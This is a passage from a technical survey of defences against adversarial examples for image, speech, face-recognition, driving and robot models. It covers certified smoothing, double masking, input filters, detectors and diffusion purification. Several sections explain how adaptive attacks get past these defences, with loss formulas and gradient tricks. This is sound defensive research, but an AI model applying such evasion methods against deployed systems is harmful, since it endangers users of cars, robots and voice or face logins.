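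Ghiasi tested a version that needs less computation on image classifiers, keeping the robust layers fixed and training only the last layers on clean examples of the new task. The classifiers stayed robust. With very few examples per class, this worked better on every measure than adversarial training on the new task. With more examples, adversarial training gave more robustness, but reusing the robust layers was still about three times as fast and more accurate on clean images. These results favour reuse in fields with little data, such as robotics.

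Researchers have also applied adversarial training to CLIP, a widely reused model that matches images with text. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several methods that retrain CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples, beginning with TeCoA. The survey of embodied AI by Li and colleagues lists Robust CLIP, which retrains the encoder on such examples without labels so that it stays robust when reused for later tasks.

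For robots, Zhang and colleagues found that they could reuse the change in an encoder's parameters. They subtract the parameters before adversarial training from those after it:

Δ = θ_robust − θ_original

They then add Δ to the encoder of a model trained for other tasks. When they have two such changes, they average them and scale the result up to the average length of the originals. Without this scaling, the average was about a quarter shorter than either change typically was, because the two were almost perpendicular.

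After this transfer, OpenVLA-OFT completed 81.2% of Goal tasks and 46.6% of long tasks against patches rebuilt for the defended model. Adversarial training directly on those tasks gave 85.4% and 43.8%, so reuse worked about as well as 50,000 further rounds of training. On a physical arm running π0, a printed patch lowered average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the transferred change raised it to 45.8%.

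The reused change protects only against attacks covered in the original training. OpenVLA completed 2.0% of Goal tasks under the attention attack with changes from Xu and colleagues' method, and 71.8% with changes from SARF. Reuse also requires encoders with the same architecture and starting parameters, so a defence learned on OpenVLA can't be transferred directly to π0. The simulated tasks all came from one benchmark, and a new robot with different cameras would be a harder test.

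Face identification is a good place to try a shared encoder, because the encoder does nearly all the processing and enrolling a new person requires no training. Speech recognisers already start from public pretrained models, though each organisation would have to check that its fine-tuning hadn't removed the robustness. In both fields, a public robust encoder would give attackers a close surrogate for every product built on it.

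## Defences with mathematical guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a limited set changes the output. Adversarial training has no such proof, so a better search might still find a successful attack. Randomised smoothing covers changes that are small in total, wherever they fall in the input, while double masking covers changes of any magnitude confined to one small area.

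### Voting over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To classify an input x, g adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of x, runs f on them and returns the most common label. The noise on each pixel value or sound sample follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

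Suppose f gives the most common label with a probability of at least pA, and any other label with a probability of at most pB. Then g returns the same label for every perturbation whose Euclidean norm is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to that value. If σ is 0.25, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, and the radius R is about 0.32.

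The proof looks at how a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies with the right label from the rest, and δ points straight at it. The share of copies with the right label then falls from pA to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of 0.16 lowers the share from 90% to about 74%, and one of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, which ties the vote. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size.

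Cohen and colleagues estimate pA because nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. They use 100 noisy copies of a picture to pick the label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound for pA, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier gave a correct and certified label for 49% of the test pictures. At a radius of 3, with more noise, it did so for 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

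Giving a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then gave no label for 12% of ordinary pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can also prevent a label with a perturbation slightly smaller than the radius.

### How small a radius of 0.32 is

One second of sound at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of norm 0.32 evenly, each sample or value changes by

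0.32 / √16,000 ≈ 0.0025 for the sound

0.32 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0008 for the image

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The attacker can concentrate the change in one area, but a change within the radius is still too small to make a sticker. A sticker that covers 2% of the image alters about 3,000 values. If it alters each by 0.5, roughly the difference between grey and white, the change has a norm of about 27, some 85 times the radius.

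An attack played through a loudspeaker falls outside the guarantee for a similar reason. Suppose the samples of ordinary speech have an average size of 0.1. An equally loud hidden command has a norm of about 13 over one second, which is 40 times the radius, and the attacker can turn up the volume. Even the figure of 0.0025 is optimistic for speech, because noise with a σ of 0.25 would be louder than the speech itself.

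### Covering the image twice

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, start from a different assumption. The attacker may put anything at all inside one square patch, anywhere in the image, but the defender knows the largest size that the patch can have. The defence blanks out parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one of them covers the patch completely wherever it is. It then works as follows:

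1. Apply each mask in turn to the image and classify every masked copy.
2. If all the copies get the same label, return it.
3. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one and apply every mask to it again.
4. If all the doubly masked versions of such a copy agree, return their label.
5. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

The guarantee holds for any image that, before a patch is added, the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. When a patch is added, some mask M covers it and the classifier gives the right label, so the first round can't be unanimous for a wrong label. A copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round either, because adding M to it covers the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the copy masked by M passes the second round, and the defence returns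 the right label.

The default is 36 masks in a 6 × 6 grid. For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, the masks have to be 64 pixels square to overlap enough. The model runs 36 times if all the masked copies agree, and another 36 times for each copy that disagrees with the majority. At most 35 copies can disagree, so the limit is 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 runs. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 9 metres. At the same speed per run, a patch that makes many copies disagree could increase the time to as much as 24 seconds, even if it never changes the label.

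On ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of network without the defence. Its certified accuracy against the 2% patch was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method, and rose to 96.4% when there were only ten kinds of object to tell apart. These results are several years old, but *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for a single label. Later work has kept the double masking. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) changes how the classifier is trained, and *PatchCURE* (2023) tries to save computation by also allowing masks on a network's internal features.

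Checking an image requires its true label, so the developer can certify a labelled test set, but the car can't check new images as it drives. The 62.1% therefore describes only the test set. Smoothing, by contrast, can give a radius for a new image within which the predicted label stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

### From labels to boxes

A detector returns boxes, and two detectors rarely agree on a corner to the last pixel, so neither a majority vote nor a test for unanimity works directly. One remedy for smoothing is to take the median of each number over the noisy copies. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) cites earlier work that certifies object detection with median smoothing. The shift calculation above also applies to a median: after a perturbation of norm ‖δ‖, it must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs,

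Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(‖δ‖/σ)

With σ at 0.25, a perturbation of 0.16 can move the median corner no further than the 26th or 74th percentile. This limits how far a box can move, but only for perturbations as small as before.

Masks work better against patches. A detector could run on every masked copy of the image and keep any box it finds in at least one of them. A patch then can't hide a stop sign if the mask over the patch leaves enough of the sign visible. However, the same rule would accept a false sign that a patch creates, and a 64-pixel mask can cover a distant sign entirely. Cropping each sign and classifying it separately avoids the second problem, but works only if the detector has found the sign.

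### Guarantees for a whole run

A certificate for one camera image isn't enough for a robot operating in a closed loop. If an attack changes the robot's movement, the next image changes too, and the certificates for the original images no longer apply. The attacker can also react to what the robot has done so far.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward over a run instead. The robot's policy, the function that chooses its actions, receives each observation with fresh random noise. The proof extends the worst-case argument for classifiers to an attacker who adapts at every step. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the result has the form

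success rate under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where p is the success rate with the noise but no attacker, and B limits the norm of all the perturbations in the run taken together. If p is 95%, σ is 0.25 and B is 0.32, the guaranteed success rate is 64%.

That budget covers the whole task. Spread over 300 colour images of OpenVLA's input size, it allows each pixel value to change by about a hundredth of one brightness step. The allowed change is even smaller for longer tasks, and a printed patch far exceeds the whole budget in a single image.

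For tasks with partial rewards, one can apply the same bound to the chance of reaching each level of reward and add up the results. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead treats finding a lower bound on the average total reward as an optimisation problem. Both methods guarantee only an average, so a robot could meet the guarantee and still hit a person in a few runs, unless the reward heavily penalises such collisions.

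Policy smoothing needs only one noisy observation per movement, so it adds little delay. Beforehand, though, the developer has to estimate p from many complete runs. This is practical in a simulator but slow on a physical arm, and a guarantee based on simulated runs applies only to the simulated robot.

Double masking would be harder to use on a VLA model. Masked copies of a clean image may well give slightly different movements, so the defence would have to accept approximate agreement. OpenVLA runs six times a second, so even one round of 36 masks would take six seconds. A mask can also cover the object the arm should pick up.

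Robots face many disturbances that a norm doesn't describe. *RobustVLA* (2025) lists external forces, distracting objects and ambiguous instructions alongside camera errors and sensor noise. A bound on pixel changes doesn't cover a push to the arm or a reworded instruction.

### Certificates for people outside the training data

Face and speaker recognition systems compare embeddings. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) argues that randomised smoothing doesn't suit this approach because the decision comes without a probability, so it uses an ordinary classifier instead of embeddings in its speaker recognition test. This substitution is unnecessary, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem on randomised smoothing requires only decisions that can be counted, such as "accept" and "reject".

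A login system could make many noisy copies of the submitted picture, compare each one with the stored vector and count the acceptances. The user need not have been in the training data, because the stored vector is part of f. If at least 90% of the copies are accepted when σ is 0.25, the smoothed system would accept every picture within 0.32 of the submitted one. If someone has added a perturbation smaller than that, the system would also have accepted the original picture, so the perturbation can't have turned a rejection into an acceptance. But the system has to recognise faces through heavy noise, and it would reject more genuine users if it required this margin at each login.

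Another approach smooths the embedding itself. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives a certificate for classes with only a few examples each, a situation much like that of newly enrolled people, although it isn't a study of face recognition. The method averages the embeddings of the noisy copies. If each embedding has length one, a perturbation can move the average by at most

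√(2/π) · ‖δ‖/σ ≈ 0.8 · ‖δ‖/σ

If the averaged vector is inside the acceptance distance by 0.2 and σ is 0.25, no perturbation smaller than about 0.06 can move it outside.

Masks seem the natural defence against adversarial glasses, which far exceed these limits, but they also hide facial features that the system needs. If the frames fill an area of 160 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, each mask in a set of 36 has to measure about 170 × 79 pixels. That is more than a quarter of the picture, and one of the masks will cover both eyes and the eyebrows. The full guarantee requires the system to give the right answer under every pair of these masks.

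Verification needs fewer runs if its only aim is to keep impostors out. The system could accept a face only if it matches the record under every mask, which takes 36 runs and no second round. One of the masks hides the glasses completely and leaves the impostor's own mouth, nose and chin visible. If those don't match the record, no pattern on the frames can get the impostor accepted. However, genuine users would have to match with their eyes covered, and the rule would make dodging easier.

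This rule resembles Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that only detects patches and gives no answer when it finds one. When Xiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, it reached 74.3% certified accuracy, more than PatchCleanser, because detecting an attack is easier than recovering the right label. They point out that a driverless car can't just stop giving answers. Giving no answer is less of a problem for a login screen, which can ask for a PIN instead.

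In speaker recognition, *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that smoothing also worked well against perturbations limited by the maximum norm. This is useful evidence, but smoothing's certificate doesn't cover these perturbations, so a stronger attack could overturn the result.

### Voting on transcripts

Smoothing relies on most of the noisy copies of an input giving the same answer, but in speech recognition their transcripts rarely match. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so a majority vote over whole sentences was no better than using a single copy.

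Olivier and Raj therefore vote on words, using ROVER, a method developed to combine different recognisers. It lines up the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. If three copies give "call the doctor no", "fall the doctor now" and "call a doctor now", the vote gives "call the doctor now", which matches none of the three. They use 16 copies, because voting time rises steeply with more. They also train the recogniser on noisy speech.

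They tested this on DeepSpeech2 with adaptive attacks, which averaged gradients over 16 random draws of the noise. The table gives results for 100 recordings. The untargeted attack was 30 decibels quieter than the speech. The last column shows how much quieter than the speech a targeted attack could be while still making the system transcribe most of the attacker's sentence, so a lower number is better for the defender.

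| Recogniser | Word error rate, no attack | Word error rate, untargeted attack | Targeted attack, decibels below speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 89% | 27 |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 71% | 16 |
| Smoothing, less noise | 9% | 43% | 14 |
| Smoothing, more noise | 14% | 46% | 8 |

When the defence added more noise, the targeted attack needed about 80 times as much energy as it did against the ordinary recogniser, enough to make it clearly audible. Olivier and Raj conclude that the defence succeeds against all inaudible attacks, which is fair for the targeted attack but too strong for the untargeted one. The untargeted attack still made more than four words in ten wrong when the perturbation was 30 decibels below the speech, and they estimate that people would find it hard to hear a perturbation more than 20 to 25 decibels below.

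None of these figures is a guarantee. Olivier and Raj's proof covers only a yes-or-no question: is the word error rate between the transcript of a noisy copy and a chosen sentence s below k? If the answer is yes with probability p, it remains yes more than half of the time for every perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Here s is the system's own transcript, so it may already contain errors. With k at 0.2, one word in a ten-word command can still change. The proof also applies to the transcript of one noisy copy, not to the result of the vote.

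Olivier and Raj didn't compute such certificates for their recognisers, because each would take tens of thousands of runs. The certified radius would have been tiny. At their lower noise setting, the noise was 10 to 14 decibels quieter than the speech for most recordings. For a ten-second recording with p at 0.9, the certified perturbation would be another 50 decibels below the noise. The untargeted attack in the table has at least a thousand times as much energy as that perturbation.

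### Newer certificates for sound

Recognising single commands is easier to certify, because the output is one label from a short list. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, smoothed a classifier of one-second spoken keywords. For about 92% of recordings, the classifier was correct and had a certified radius above zero. The typical certified perturbation was 84 decibels quieter than the signal at the lowest level of smoothing noise and 66 decibels quieter at the highest. These limits come partly from the test, because the median radius was the largest that 10,000 noisy copies of a recording can establish. Accuracy also barely fell as the noise increased, so stronger noise might have certified louder perturbations.

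Park and colleagues mainly warn that two certificates with the same radius can mean different things, because a system can add the noise to the waveform or to the features computed from it. On environmental sounds, certified accuracy was 68.4% with noise added to the features and 65.5% with noise added to the waveform. The higher figure doesn't indicate better protection against changes to the sound, because a limit on changes to the features doesn't directly give a limit on changes to the waveform. Image certificates avoid much of this ambiguity, since researchers normally add the noise to the pixels.

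Other recent work certifies the meaning of a reply rather than a transcript. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) studies a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Without a defence, perturbations at or below the predicted threshold of hearing forced a reply of the attacker's choice in 91.7% of trials. Training with noise reduced this to 8.3%, but that version has no guarantee. A second version, which votes over 1,000 noisy copies, has a guarantee for perturbations about 26 decibels below the hearing threshold. The attacks that the training resisted had about 400 times that energy, which is why Shamsaie and Modarressi call their certificate a floor.

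### Physical changes outside the certified set

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius can't be improved without knowing more about f, because for any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. *Position* (2025) explains that smoothing with ordinary noise protects against additive perturbations. Rotating a sign by a few degrees is barely noticeable to a person but changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. A better calculation of the radius therefore wouldn't be enough to cover physical changes, which need a different kind of certificate.

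*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* cites work on certificates for image transformations and deformations. For rotation, the method takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for randomly rotated copies of an image instead of noisy ones, which gives a range of angles within which the label stays the same. But a guarantee for a rotated sign doesn't cover a rotated sign with a sticker on it, even if a separate certificate covers the sticker.

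Double masking suits stickers better, but its guarantee only covers patches up to a set share of the image, and a sticker of fixed size fills more of the image as the camera gets closer. Halving the distance roughly quadruples that share, so a patch that fills 2% of the view at 20 metres fills about 8% at 10 metres. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% for 2% patches and 46.1% for 8% patches. The developer therefore has to choose masks for the closest distance that matters.

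The single-patch defence assumes that an attacker uses only one sticker, but Eykholt and colleagues put several on their stop sign. Xiang and colleagues handle two patches by combining masks in pairs. With 36 mask positions, this increases the number of runs in the first round from 36 to 630. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

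Neither defence allows for strong changes to the whole image, which a projector or a laser can make. With speech, there may be no clean input to compare with. For example, DolphinAttack plays a whole command while the user is silent.

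## Filtering and detecting manipulated inputs

A filter changes the input before the model receives it, and a detector flags inputs that appear manipulated. Both can protect a model that its owner can't or doesn't want to retrain. Neither has a guarantee like those of randomised smoothing and double masking, so the evidence for them depends on how strong the tested attacks were.

### Rounding, smoothing and comparing

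Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, and median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Both are forms of feature squeezing. Rounding to multiples of q gives

g(x) = q · round(x / q)

If the perturbation is much smaller than q, most values round to the same number with or without it.

A recording is also a list of numbers, so the same formula applies to sound. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested it on one-second spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". The attack could change each sample by at most 5 units, and the filter rounded samples to multiples of 256, so the attack altered at most about 2% of the rounded samples. The filter reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1%, while accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%.

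Another image filter, the autoencoder, did badly on speech. It compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. This had removed perturbations from images when the attacker didn't know about the filter, but Yang and colleagues' autoencoder raised the word error rate on clean audiobook recordings from 12.4% to 30.0%.

A filter can also serve as a detector. The system runs the model on both the original and the filtered input, and rejects the input if the outputs differ too much:

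d(f(x), f(g(x))) > t

Here d measures the difference and t is a threshold. An adversarial example often depends on precise values, so a small change tends to break it but usually has little effect on ordinary speech. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) extended this test from images to speech, using the share of differing characters as d. They attacked two recognisers, Mozilla's DeepSpeech and Google's Lingvo, with 100 recordings from a public collection. For attacks that inserted a chosen sentence, each of five filters had a detection accuracy of 95% to 100%. For a perturbation that only spoiled the transcript, accuracy was 83% to 92%.

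Filtering sometimes also recovered the right words. One attack had turned "this is no place for you" into "hey google", and four of the five filters restored the original sentence exactly. Another attack, optimised to survive echoes, was harder to remove. After rounding, the recogniser still output "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment", which is close to what the attacker wanted.

### Hidden gradients

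The attackers in these tests did not account for the filter. An adaptive attacker includes it in the search, but a simple gradient search can fail and make the defence look stronger than it is. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in x leaves g(x) the same. The search therefore gets no direction and stops, even though some perturbations survive the rounding and still fool the model.

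In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to get round this for images. The attacker uses the real filter to compute the model's output, but treats the filter as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

gradient of L(f(g(x))) at x ≈ gradient of L(f(z)) at z = g(x)

An attacker can estimate gradients through a filter g by treating it as the identity function, provided g(x) is close to x. For more complicated filters, the attacker can use a differentiable approximation. If the filter makes random choices, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients over those choices. Many image defences that had reported good results failed under these attacks.

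Yang and colleagues found the same with speech. When they optimised attacks through rounding, median smoothing and downsampling, 90% to 100% of the attacks produced the chosen sentence. They considered the extra noise needed to defeat rounding too slight to matter, but their measurements don't support this. On audiobook recordings, the peak of the perturbation rose from 36 decibels below the speech to 11 decibels below, about 18 times the amplitude, which made the attack much easier to hear.

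To get past a detector that compares transcripts, the attacker needs the same sentence in both:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y*) + L(f(g(x + δ)), y*)

Hussain and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech. The middle columns show how often their detector was right, where 50% is no better than guessing. The adaptive attacks in the third column had the same limit on loudness. The last column shows how far below the speech the perturbation peaked in attacks that defeated the detector. Without a defence, the perturbation peaked 45 decibels below the speech.

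| Filter | Detection, ordinary attack | Detection, adaptive attack | Decibels below speech when defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting high and low frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | 44 |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | 37 |
| Downsampling | 100% | 50% | 33 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 17 |
| Mel extraction and inversion | 100% | 95.5% | 15 |

The last two filters rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. Mel extraction keeps the strength of each frequency band and discards the phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. Inversion then estimates a new waveform from the band strengths. Linear predictive coding models each 25 milliseconds of sound as noise passing through a vocal tract. A perturbation affects the rebuilt sound only if it changes the description, so it needs to be about 30 times larger than on an undefended recogniser.

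Hussain and colleagues attribute the contrast with images to the length of the output. An image attack has to force one label before and after filtering, while a speech attack has to get every piece of both the unfiltered and the filtered transcript right. Long outputs also made speech attacks harder to transfer between models. If this explanation is correct, filters should protect short commands less well, and simple filters do seem to fail completely on them. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested five smoothing, downsampling and frequency filters against adaptive attacks on a recogniser of single spoken digits, and the recogniser's accuracy was 0% or 1% with every filter.

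Even the results for Mel inversion come from a single search of 5,000 steps, and a better search might need less noise. Hussain and colleagues also tested the adaptive attack only when it aimed to produce a chosen sentence, so it is unclear how well the detector would work against an adaptive attacker who just wants to ruin the transcript. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) points out that Rajaratnam and colleagues reported high detection rates for compression, band-pass filtering and panning without trying any adaptive attack.

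### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model generates images or sounds by removing noise in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model for purification, the removal of a perturbation before the main model receives the input. DiffPure first adds random noise z:

noisy input = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z

The number a is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The noise overwhelms the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, producing an image similar to the clean images it was trained on, which don't contain the perturbation.

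The developers tested DiffPure with an adaptive attack that combined approximate gradients with EOT. It raised accuracy under attack over earlier purifiers by 11.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and by 15.6 points on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Because the portrait test involved classifying pictures rather than matching identities, it provides little evidence about whether a purified face still matches its stored record.

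Wu and colleagues adapted the method to speech as AudioPure. They tested it against an adaptive attacker that knew the whole defence, computed gradients through the denoising, and took 100 steps. The table gives the percentage of spoken digits each system recognised. The adversarially trained system learned from attacks limited by the maximum norm.

| Defence | No attack | Maximum-norm attack | Euclidean-norm attack |
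|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 |

AudioPure doesn't need examples of attacks in advance, which probably helps explain why it did equally well against both. Adversarial training did better against a black-box attack that queried the system, keeping 92% accuracy to AudioPure's 86%, although the paper's summary gives the impression that AudioPure was better in every test.

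AudioPure keeps the principle of purification but replaces the image model with a diffusion model trained on waveforms. Turning the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and purifying that picture kept only 49% accuracy under the Euclidean-norm attack. Wu and colleagues also had to change the noise settings, because DiffPure's formulas left audible noise in the output. On a second collection of keywords, with recordings of different lengths, AudioPure kept 61% accuracy under a weaker, ten-step attack.

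The defender has to choose how much noise to add. Noise obscures the differences between clean and adversarial inputs, but also those between words such as "two" and "three". Against the quietest ten-step attacks, accuracy was 94% with one diffusion step and 67% with ten, because more noise erases more of the word. When the attack could be eight times larger, accuracy was 0% with one diffusion step and 69% with five.

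This tradeoff suggests that purification is better suited to faint perturbations than to printed patches. Noise strong enough to drown out a bright patch on a robot's table would also hide many of the objects. Weaker noise might leave the patch in place, and the diffusion model could then rebuild it as an ordinary object.

A diffusion purifier is also harder to attack than a rounding filter, so a good result may only mean that the attack was weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) says that earlier attacks failed because gradients vanished or exploded over the purifier's many steps, the calculation used too much memory, and the noise was random. It addresses these problems and succeeds against diffusion purifiers for images. AudioPure appeared eight months earlier, so its 84% was measured without this attack.

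For voice identification, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes DAP, a purifier that starts from the attacked recording without adding noise first. The speech sounds better afterwards, but the method takes longer. It also needs a large collection of adversarial recordings for training, so unlike AudioPure, it requires knowing the attacks beforehand.

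### Agreement between parts

A speech recogniser should transcribe the first half of a recording in much the same way whether or not it also receives the second half. Yang and colleagues used this property, called temporal dependency, to detect altered recordings. They transcribed the first half alone and compared it with the first half of the full transcript. For the clean sentence "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps". For a recording altered to be transcribed as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half alone gave "he goes cancer".

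The evaluation used 50 recordings from each of two collections. In a random pair of one adversarial and one clean recording, the adversarial one was less consistent about 93% of the time. The test needs sentences because a one-second command contains too little to compare.

Yang and colleagues did try adaptive attacks. When the attacker optimised for the same cutting point as the defender, the 93% fell to between 61% and 67%. Choosing the cutting point at random raised it to between 79% and 89%, and they concluded that the test resisted the attacks they had tried. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined the same detector again. According to Hussain and colleagues, its attack fooled the detector every time with very little added noise. The attack included several cutting points in its loss:

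minimise L(f(x + δ), y*) + Σ over k of L(f(first part k of x + δ), first part k of y*)

The cutting point is now one more condition to average over, like the viewing angle in an attack on a road sign.

The equivalent test for a car compares video frames. A stop sign shouldn't vanish or turn into a speed limit sign between two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart. Software can predict where each object should appear next and report those that jump, disappear or change class. This should expose a perturbation inserted into only a few frames, but it is a poor defence against stickers. An attack optimised over many distances and angles is designed to cause the same error in every frame. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers nearly did so in their drive-by test, and the software could flag the few correct readings as errors.

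A robot's camera image changes whenever the arm moves, so a consistency test has to predict the effect of the movement. Some robot models predict the next image, but Li, Yang and Wang showed that an attack can change the movement without changing the prediction. In face recognition, comparing frames of a login video doesn't help against adversarial glasses that the person wears throughout. Comparing parts of the face is more promising, though it resembles the masking rule for certified verification.

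All these detectors look for instability, and attacks with a precise goal tend to be less stable. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022) looked for unusual patterns in a recogniser's decision boundaries around each recording. Their detector caught every attack that inserted a chosen sentence, but only 57% of simple one-step attacks on DeepSpeech and 22% of those on DeepSpeech2. None of these attacks was designed to evade it. WaveGuard was also less effective against attacks that only spoil a transcript. Detection is therefore most useful for voice assistants, where attackers usually need a specific command.

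### Two tasks in one car

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* compares the main defences on two camera-based driving tasks. For the first, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a widely used detector, to find only stop signs. For the second, they used Supercombo, the network in Comma.ai's driver-assistance system OpenPilot, to estimate the distance to the car ahead in recorded drives.

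The attacks on both tasks were random noise, the fast gradient sign method and Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The signs were also attacked with RP2 stickers and with SimBA, which tries small random changes and keeps the ones that lower the detector's confidence. For the car ahead, the additional attack was a digital patch updated in every frame.

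The defences were median blurring, rounding to fewer brightness levels, random changes such as resizing and padding, adversarial training, diffusion repair, and contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains the detector to give similar vectors for altered versions of one picture and different vectors for different pictures. The table shows results under the fast gradient sign method attack. A positive distance error means the car ahead seemed farther away than it was, and the sign-detection score is mean average precision.

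| Defence | Distance error, within 20 m | Distance error, 60–80 m | Stop-sign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +18.3 m | +4.7 m | 72.7% |
| Median blurring | +17.6 m | +1.0 m | 85.5% |
| Fewer brightness levels | +19.5 m | −0.9 m | 74.0% |
| Random changes | +4.6 m | −22.0 m | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | +4.2 m | +0.2 m | 88.6% |
| Contrastive learning | not tested | not tested | 75.7–79.7% |
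| Diffusion repair | +6.6 m | −5.0 m | 97.8% |

Median blurring helped with signs but hardly with the distance to a nearby car, where an error is most dangerous. Random changes helped with that distance but hardly with signs. So a simple filter that works for one network may not work for another, even if both use the same kind of camera.

Random resizing makes distance harder to judge, because apparent size is one of the main clues to how far away a car is. Sign recognition depends less on size, since a stop sign that looks slightly larger is still recognisable. With this filter, the errors were almost the same under every attack, including plain noise, which had shifted the unprotected estimate by only 0.3 metres at close range. These errors would make a car at 10 metres appear to be at about 15, and one at 70 metres appear to be at about 48. The filter seems to have removed much of the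 distance information along with the perturbation.

Adversarial training also had different effects on the two tasks. Training the distance network on the moving patch reduced its close-range error under the fast gradient sign method from 18.3 to 3.3 metres, but training the sign detector on RP2 stickers lowered its score under the same attack from 72.7% to 40.8%. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference, since the detector learned from only 416 pictures and the distance network from 9,600 frames.

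Training on a mixture of attacks was more dependable, but it had drawbacks. It reduced the close-range error caused by the moving patch from 29.6 to 4.9 metres. Under plain noise, however, the same network underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43 metres, which could make a car brake for no reason. Against RP2 stickers, the detector trained on the mixture scored 82.0% on signs, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary detector, although their test pictures were not all the same.

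Diffusion repair was the only defence that clearly improved both tasks under both the gradient attack and the physical-style patches. It raised the sign score from 89.0% to 93.7% with RP2 stickers and reduced the close-range error from 29.6 to 8.4 metres with the moving patch. But it made distant cars seem 3 to 5 metres too close, regardless of the attack.

Auto-PGD caused the largest distance errors, up to 34.5 metres, but had little effect on sign detection. It left the sign score at 95.1%, while random noise lowered it to 70.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a detector with a single class is hard for Auto-PGD to attack. An optimised attack should normally do more damage than random changes of the same size, so the search may also have failed, or Auto-PGD may have been limited to smaller changes than the noise. Because the attack was so weak, the sign score of 99.5% after diffusion repair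 is little evidence that diffusion works.

None of the attacks was optimised through a filter or rebuilt against a retrained network, so all these results may overstate how well the defences work. The tests also measured model errors, not braking. Chen and colleagues suggest combining filters that work well on different tasks. This could cover more of the known attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns that a group of weak defences still seems weak against an attacker who knows about them all.

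### Time and lost detail

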